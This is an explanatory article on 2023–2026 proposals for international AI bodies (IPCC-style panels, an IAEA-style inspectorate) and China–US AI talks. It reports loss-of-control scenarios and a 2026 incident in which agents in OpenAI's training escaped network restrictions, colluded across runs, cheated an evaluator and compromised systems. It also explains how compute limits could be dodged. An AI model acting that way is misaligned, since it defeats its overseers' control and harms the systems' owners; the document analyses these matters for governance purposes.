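# Proposals for international AI governance bodies and the China–United States dialogue on AI safety in 2023

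## The situation in 2023: the risks, the rivals and the ways they could talk

In 2023 governments, AI companies and scientists proposed international bodies to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals ranged from a panel of scientists that would write reports to an agency whose inspectors could enter data centres. Researchers and officials from China and the United States, the two leading countries in the field, also began to meet about those risks, in settings that ranged from a gathering of professors at an English country house to talks between presidents. Nearly all of this activity concerned frontier models.

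### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The British government helped to spread the term while preparing an international AI safety summit for November 2023. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, applied the term to general-purpose models that could handle many tasks at least as well as the best models of the day. In practice, these were large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The definition excluded programs that excel at a single task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

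A definition of this sort changes as the technology does. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), instead defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that might have abilities that could threaten public safety. They conceded that which models qualified would change as society's defences improved, and that their definition was not yet precise enough for binding law. The problem of defining frontier AI is still open. A group of mostly Chinese institutions, with British and other foreign participants, wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The report defines frontier AI by capability, includes agents and robots built on the models, and sets no threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). This definition suits a survey of risks but would be awkward in a treaty,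 because inspectors need a threshold they can measure against.

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word and adjusting when it is wrong. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, curated set of examples to shape how it behaves. Pre-training takes the vast majority of the computing power. The UK government estimated that the most capable models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and expected that figure to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon. The computing power used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. So only a few organisations could build a frontier model. All of them needed large numbers of advanced chips, which is why so many proposals for control start with hardware.

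Hardware does not fully determine what a model can do, though. Anyone with access to a finished model can improve it cheaply with better prompts, added tools or a little extra training. Developers could not predict which abilities a larger training run would produce, and users sometimes found abilities that the developers' tests had missed.

### Three risks

The most concrete worry was that someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In 2023, according to the UK government, models could already explain how to acquire dangerous materials and help troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but no study had properly compared that help with an ordinary web search, and significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained. Criminals were further along with cyber attacks, using AI to imitate the voices of trusted contacts and write persuasive fraudulent messages.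 It was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. That assessment is now dated, because by November 2026 the World Internet Conference counted criminal misuse, along with risks to critical systems, among the dangers that had already done considerable real-world harm.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The British paper described two ways this could happen. In one, organisations hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back is too difficult, even though nobody intended this. In the other, a system itself acts to gain influence and reduce human control. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious instruction or from a goal its developers never meant to give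 it, since many goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere. The abilities could include manipulating people, hacking, or copying itself to other machines. In 2023 the UK government found early signs of some of these abilities, none sufficient to pose a significant risk, and called the scenario "hotly disputed". Many experts thought it very unlikely, while some researchers considered it the default result of the path AI development was on.

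The risk of military escalation does not depend on frontier models. If an autonomous drone or ship fires without a commander's order, the other side sees an attack and has little time to find out whether it was a malfunction or a decision. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), the Institute for Law & AI's survey of proposals, describes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such an agreement would reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far a human had intended an act. However, much of the safety discussion avoided military uses. The World Internet Conference excludes them from its study. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advised organisers to avoid dwelling on them, because discussing national security encourages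 zero-sum thinking. The advice is reasonable for keeping a meeting civil, but it leaves the risk that most directly involves the two countries' armed forces to governments that were barely talking at the time.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, gave two reasons why AI needs international bodies. First, people in one country can use a model built in another, and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state's own rules may fail to protect even its own citizens. Second, states expect large geopolitical benefits from AI, which makes each of them reluctant to regulate alone.

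### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored at around the human median on calculus questions, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored below most people.

The first large public reaction was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Meeting those conditions was most of the difficulty that later proposals tried to solve. A pause kept only by American companies would not include all key actors, and in 2023 no one had a way to verify either side's conduct. The signatories also recommended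 tracking large pools of computing power but did not say who would do it across borders. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no leading laboratory adopted the pause.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, the Center called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific measures, which made it easy to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified three among the more than 370 signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety also lists Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology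 Institute.

The four academics' signatures did not commit China to anything. Still, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judges that the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in this statement and at the Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth. Two of the four also stayed involved. Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the first of the scientists' meetings that autumn, and Zeng Yi is a co-lead of the World Internet Conference's 2026 report.

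Proposals for institutions followed almost at once. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of OpenAI called in spring 2023 for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most powerful AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea.

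### Washington and Beijing

Early 2023 was a poor time for talks between China and the United States. Beijing had cancelled several regular talks between the two armed forces, including those between senior commanders and those on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. At the start of February 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, and Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day. High-level military contact resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November.

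A more lasting dispute over chips underlay these incidents. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced two sets of restrictions on China. One required a licence to export advanced computing chips, or goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. The other covered chipmaking equipment and help with chipmaking from American citizens and companies. Applications for licences to supply Chinese-owned factories would face a "presumption of denial" if the factories made logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. The bureau justified the restrictions by saying that China used such technology to develop weapons and speed up military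 decisions, and it also cited human rights abuses.

A lesser-known part of the 2022 package bears on every later proposal for inspections, because it shows that on-site verification in China already needed the threat of trade restrictions, even for ordinary trade. American officials carry out checks abroad to see who uses an exported product, and a host government can stall them. Under the new policy, if a check had not taken place within 60 days of the request, the company would go on a list of unverified firms. After another 60 days of obstruction, it could go on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

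The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker, soon began selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced tighter rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It dropped connection speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, roughly computing power relative to the chip's size. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country and required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might pass.

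The controls have since become a subject of bargaining. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The US government later approved some exports of the H200, but in July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the approved chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

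China's interim measures on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, took effect on 15 August 2023. They applied to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempted research that stayed inside a company. Providers had to keep output in line with "core socialist values", and services able to sway public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

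A draft standard of 11 October showed what an assessment might involve. According to *AI Safety in China #4* by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, a provider would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% had to pass, and test the model on 1,000 questions with a pass rate of at least 90%. The draft listed 31 hazards, including discrimination and breaches of commercial rules as well as forbidden political content. It did not focus on help with weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI thought regulators could later extend the same methods to frontier risks, which was plausible but still only a possibility in 2023. The measures did establish that the Chinese state could make companies test models before release. In the United States, some leading companies had by then made voluntary commitments to test theirs.

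### Official and unofficial talks

In diplomacy, Track 1 talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between scientists, former officials and other private individuals, and nothing they say binds a government. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, but the serving officials attend in a personal capacity.

The standard example of Track 2 is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onwards to discuss limiting nuclear weapons. The organisers relied on the idea that scientists could set aside national loyalties for a few days and work on a shared technical problem. Historians cited by Guest and colleagues consider this idea partly a myth, but a useful one, because it maintained goodwill through periods of hostility between the governments.

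Pugwash also shows what can go wrong. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. The conferences lost credibility in the United States because they took a good deal of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman many Americans considered friendly to communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Other people thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. Guest and colleagues expected a similar imbalance in meetings on AI, with Chinese participants closer to the state on average and less free to speak. Those ties could also help, since officials are more likely to listen to returning participants they trust.

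### Four jobs for an international body

Track 1 talks may end in a treaty or a new organisation. Such an organisation can assess evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science, or set rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. It can also check compliance, as the IAEA's inspectors do, or carry out research, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, does. Governments would need to provide experts and data for a panel, agree on common rules, or give a shared laboratory money and access to models. Compliance checks are the hardest for them to accept, because a state must let outsiders examine things it would rather keep from its rivals.

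Ho and colleagues divided the work more finely, into eight functions, and grouped these into four proposed bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence, and an AI Safety Project would do research. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them. They also listed existing efforts to perform these functions. The only one they listed for controlling the inputs to AI, such as chips, was export controls. The United States and its allies were using these controls, the most forceful instrument of international AI governance in 2023, against China.

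Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

- building agreement among scientists
- building agreement among governments and setting norms
- coordinating national policies and regulations
- enforcing standards or bans
- keeping relations stable and responding to emergencies
- doing research jointly
- sharing out the benefits of AI, or access to it

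Five of the seven fit the four jobs fairly well, with norm-setting and policy coordination both counted as rule-setting. The other two, emergency response and the distribution of benefits, do not fit but still matter. A warning line between governments can be useful even if they agree on no rules. A body could also offer access to advanced AI to states that otherwise have little reason to join.

Actual proposals usually combine more than one model. The survey lists the Advanced AI Governance Organization under both policy coordination and enforcement. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted an agency like the IAEA to manage dangerous systems and share AI's benefits with poorer countries. The Multilateral AGI Consortium would put the most advanced research in a single international facility and forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of compute, so the laboratory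 would depend on worldwide enforcement. Such combinations can make political sense, as the IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. They also make a proposal harder to judge, because an argument for the easy part can seem to support the hard part. Maas and Villalobos found most of the proposals vague about the specific features their institutions would need.

### March to November 2023

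| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 22 May | OpenAI founders propose a counterpart to the IAEA |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| 12 June | Guterres supports the idea of an AI agency like the IAEA |
| 11 July | Ho and colleagues publish their four institutional models |
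| 15 August | China's interim measures on generative AI take effect |
| 11 October | China publishes a draft security standard for generative AI |
| 17 October | United States tightens its chip export controls |
| 18 October | Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| October | Chinese and Western scientists meet at Ditchley Park |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
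| 15 November | Biden and Xi meet in California |

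## A scientific panel to assess the risks of AI

A scientific panel assesses evidence for governments but has no power over them, which made it the least demanding kind of body proposed in 2023. Most people who wanted one cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the model.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments nominate experts, who read the published work on climate change and write long reports on what it establishes. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Governments also help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve a short summary for policymakers.

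The approval process is unusual. Ho and colleagues explain that government representatives and scientists go through the summary line by line, and that any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. A government can therefore negotiate wording and emphasis, but it cannot insert a claim that the report contradicts. Once it has approved the text, it will find it hard to dismiss.

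An assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

### Two proposals from 2023

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues outlined a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would cover the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. It might study how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, and which dangerous abilities advanced systems could acquire. Ideally, all regions would have seats in its main decision-making bodies, and scientists would dominate the working groups. Ho and colleagues noted that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for such a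 body to assess, and suggested that it encourage more by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

People closer to the industry proposed the International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the case for it on 19 October in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wanted the coming summit at Bletchley Park to create a body that could tell governments which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and how they might develop over the next three years.

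Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller outline. It limited the panel to safety and security and gave it no regulatory authority. The panel would begin purely as a fact-finding exercise, use agreed measures of progress where they existed, and help develop them where they did not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of the proposal's seven authors.

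The proposed panel resembles the IPCC less than the comparison suggests. Like the IPCC, it would gather existing science and leave policy to others. But computer scientists would run it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and neither text gives governments a part in approving the findings. The panel could work much faster without that step, but government approval is the main thing that commits governments to the IPCC's conclusions.

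### The argument for a panel

The case for either body has three premises:

1. States disagree about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is.
2. States that share the facts are more likely to agree on what to do.
3. A neutral body can supply those facts.

In 2023, even experts disagreed about the facts, including whether AI could cause human extinction. Many politicians had no settled view, and Suleyman and Schmidt thought this basic lack of understanding was the real obstacle. But some of the disagreement between states concerned values, which no report on model capabilities will settle. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasts Western approaches, which rest on rights and democratic values, with China's, which defines risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

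It is harder to judge whether shared facts lead to agreement, because the precedents are mixed. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. The panel that studies the ozone layer is often cited as a success, but it works under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that commits states to act on the problem. Shared facts could even make agreement less likely. If a panel showed convincingly that the next generation of models would bring a large economic or military advantage, rival governments might well speed up AI development.

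The premise about neutrality looks weakest. When governments began nominating climate scientists to the IPCC, an established discipline helped protect them from political pressure. Ho and colleagues pointed out that experts on AI risk would have no comparable protection. Chatham House also warns that some scientists bring political views to their work, and that governments can co-opt or blame "independent" expertise.

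Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a consensus, but they still judged a commission worthwhile in most circumstances. That seems right, because a panel costs little and, even if it fails to bring governments together, can inform the many countries that have no experts of their own on frontier models.

### Speed, secrecy and consensus

An obvious practical objection is that a panel modelled on the IPCC would be too slow. If governments had begun a seven-year cycle when OpenAI released GPT-4, the first report would be due in 2030. But a panel on AI need not copy the IPCC's timetable, which allows for a vast literature and several rounds of review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that each working group produce a semi-annual report and an update six months later,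 so that the annual report could start from those findings. Ho and colleagues thought that the pace of change might call for something looser, such as advisory panels with less formal authority.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to. The longer proposal included protections for intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing details. If a company refused, the panel would use public information. Companies, including the one Amodei ran, would therefore decide what unpublished information the panel saw.

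Requiring consensus could also weaken the findings, since forty people can most easily agree on statements that none of them objects to. The usual remedy is to publish the disagreements. But cautious findings can help negotiators, who can use a modest one that both Chinese and American experts accept. Either side can dismiss a bolder finding that only its rival's experts support.

### The International AI Safety Report

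The Bletchley summit led to a report instead of a permanent panel. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries present agreed on 2 November to support an international "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, became its chair. It later became the International AI Safety Report. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes that the report's secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

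Independent experts write the report by reviewing existing research. Governments have a much smaller role than they do in the IPCC. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the 30 nations invited to the summit, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could each nominate a member of an advisory panel. The nominees advise the chair and promote the findings at home. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that they give only technical feedback and that the writers decide the final content. A government that "backs" an edition therefore contributes an adviser and some prestige, but does not approve the content.

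| Edition | Published | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 countries, including China and the United States, with the EU and UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 30 countries, including China and the United States, with the EU, UN and OECD |
| Two shorter updates | October and November 2025 | The advisory panel for the 2026 edition |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 29 countries, including China but not the United States, with the EU, UN and OECD |

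Chinese experts have taken part at several levels. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its writers, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University among its senior advisers. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel. Zhang and Zeng had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the Chinese participants came partly from a small group that already took the subject seriously. They may not represent Chinese scientific opinion as a whole, though the same may be true of some of their Western colleagues.

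The rules on disagreement are fairly good. The UK government's (2024) published procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views if attempts at consensus fail. The clearest case in the January 2025 edition was loss of control, which some experts considered implausible and others likely, while a third group thought the probability modest but the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention. Reporting all three views shows readers that the question is open, which a compromise sentence would have hidden.

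By 2026 the literature had grown, but it was still small compared with that of climate science. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary from a British think tank, counts 1,451 references in the report's second edition, about a tenth as many as the papers behind the IPCC assessment. The experts concluded that AI was improving faster than many of them had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing risk were improving but still insufficient.

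The United States did not back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed. For the first edition, it had nominated Saif Khan, a Department of Commerce official, according to TechRound. American academics such as Stuart Russell still contributed in 2026, so the report lost little expertise, but it no longer had a connection to the government that regulates most of the leading AI companies.

### The UN's scientific panel

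The UN took longer to set up a panel but gave it a firmer legal basis. Member states promised one in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, after a UN advisory body had recommended it. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. The Panel must synthesise existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it may issue shorter briefs when it sees fit. The resolution limits the Panel to non-military matters, so its mandate excludes the danger that an autonomous weapon might set off a conflict between China and the United States.

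Governments had disagreed over how much influence they should have over the Panel. According to Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries asked for a modest role in guiding it and more say over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the Panel should decide its own rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states makes such decisions.

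Secretary-General Guterres put forward 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two are Chinese (Haitao Song and Jian Wang) and two are American (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer). All members serve for three years in a personal capacity and, as UN experts, promise not to take instructions from any government.

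The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported.

According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She did not dispute any fact about AI, so better evidence from a panel would not have answered her. The Chinese delegate supported the Panel but asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a core issue. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Panel's Russian member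 had close ties to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) would follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already did not. It could not say how much AI had raised the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

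The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned above all that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may lose the chance to act while they wait for it. This complicates the case for any panel, because if governments treat its conclusions as a condition for acting, it could delay the decisions it was meant to inform. The report reached a Chinese audience through Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

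The first brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September. It dealt with an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief's summary gives no probability of a severe loss of control and recommends no policy, though it reviews options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. The Panel's experts did not treat the end of the incident as proof that people would keep control of more capable agents.

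### How the two bodies compare

Both bodies have largely answered the objection about speed. The Safety Report team published its second full edition about a year after the first, with two updates in between, and the UN Panel assessed the OpenAI incident in about two months. A year is still a long time in this field, though. The UN Panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which amounts to three- to eightfold growth in a year. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, the length would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

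The UN Panel gave up some checking to publish its brief quickly. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel published this one as an advance unedited version. Still, the brief does little to support the view that consensus always weakens a panel's conclusions. The members wrote in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

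The July report contains a better example of dilution. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared its definition of AI with those of the OECD and the EU and found that the Panel's revision further obscured the role of the people who design and train the systems. He conceded that elsewhere the members did attribute harm to decisions about design and deployment. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" in which nobody need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members doubted which points.

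Neither body is fully independent. One government commissioned the Safety Report and houses its secretariat. The UN Panel answers to no single state, but four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such connections would rule out many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for the companies that build them. As a compromise, the Oxford group had proposed allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group.

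The two bodies also share some people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf contributed to the Safety Report and sit on the UN Panel. The Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. The Panel mainly adds a wider membership and a formal route to every government. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

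Access to company data has improved least since 2023. Both bodies review existing research, and neither can require a company to hand over a model or its test results. Access may be shrinking. The UN Panel observed that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, which leaves outside researchers with less to study. For its brief on the OpenAI incident, the Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

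## An agency with the power to inspect: the nuclear model and its limits

A scientific panel can warn that a model is dangerous, but it has no right to enter the data centre where a company is training one. In 2023 several prominent people called for an inspectorate that could check whether states or companies keep agreed limits. They most often cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example.

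### Calls for an agency

In April 2023 Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, called in *The Economist* for an International Agency for AI. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus quotes their request for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body that governments, companies, charities and universities would guide together. They did not insist on inspectors. Wright (2023) noted in *The world's very big AI test* that the article also offered "a softer kind of model", the International Civil Aviation Organization. In May, to Marcus's surprise, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that he supported the idea of an international agency.

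On 22 May Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the best-known version, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted "something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI far more capable than people. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then make it law.

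The founders also said that the agency should not decide what an AI may say, and that models well below the threshold should not need licences or audits. The founders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict control of future systems and light regulation of the ones it was already selling.

UN Secretary-General Guterres backed the proposal for an AI watchdog agency on 12 June but noted that only member states could create it, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). Lederer (2023) reported in *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies* that he chose the IAEA as a model because it is "knowledge-based" and has some regulatory powers. The advisory body he appointed that autumn later decided not to recommend such an agency.

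### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a Statute that required it to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that recipients did not use its help for weapons. Its broadest powers come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which allowed the five states that already had nuclear weapons to keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material.

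*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. A state declares its nuclear facilities, and the operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and stays in each one. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and sometimes at random with little notice. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and compare the building with its declared floor plan. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material. A state could divert a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors measure many containers roughly and a random sample of them precisely.

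This accounting relies on a fixed unit called the significant quantity, the IAEA's estimate of how much material a state needs for one bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect the loss of this amount before anyone could finish building a weapon with it, and they aim for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Critics think a bomb may need only an eighth to a half as much, but the amount depends on physics and does not shrink much from year to year.

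The system has worked well at declared sites and poorly elsewhere. As of 2023, no state had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT (North Korea left first), and Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity from a facility under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq nearly succeeded, working partly in buildings next to declared ones, and inspectors learned of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country at 24 hours' notice. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted one. The IAEA still learns of suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, so an AI agency would probably also depend on those of the large powers.

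### Computing power in place of plutonium

The comparison with nuclear inspections supports an AI agency only if dangerous AI requires something scarce and detectable, inspectors can count it, states let the inspectors in, and someone punishes breaches.

Inspectors can track plutonium because it is rare and radioactive, and tracking it is useful because obtaining weapons material is the hardest part of making a bomb. For AI, the nearest equivalent is training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: a large training run uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations used in training is a measurable proxy for a model's capability. Data and algorithms are much harder to track.

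Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, above which developers had to report to the government. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in real training it may manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs

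10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts. An operation that size is hard to hide.

The limit resembles a significant quantity but is much less stable. If a better algorithm produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, 2,900 chips would be enough and the run would be legal. A developer could spread the original run over ten sites with 2,900 chips each, or over a full year with about 7,900 chips in total. It could also stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and use its remaining computing power to run many copies of the model or give each copy longer to work on a problem, in which case some dangerous abilities might appear only after the inspectors had stopped counting operations.

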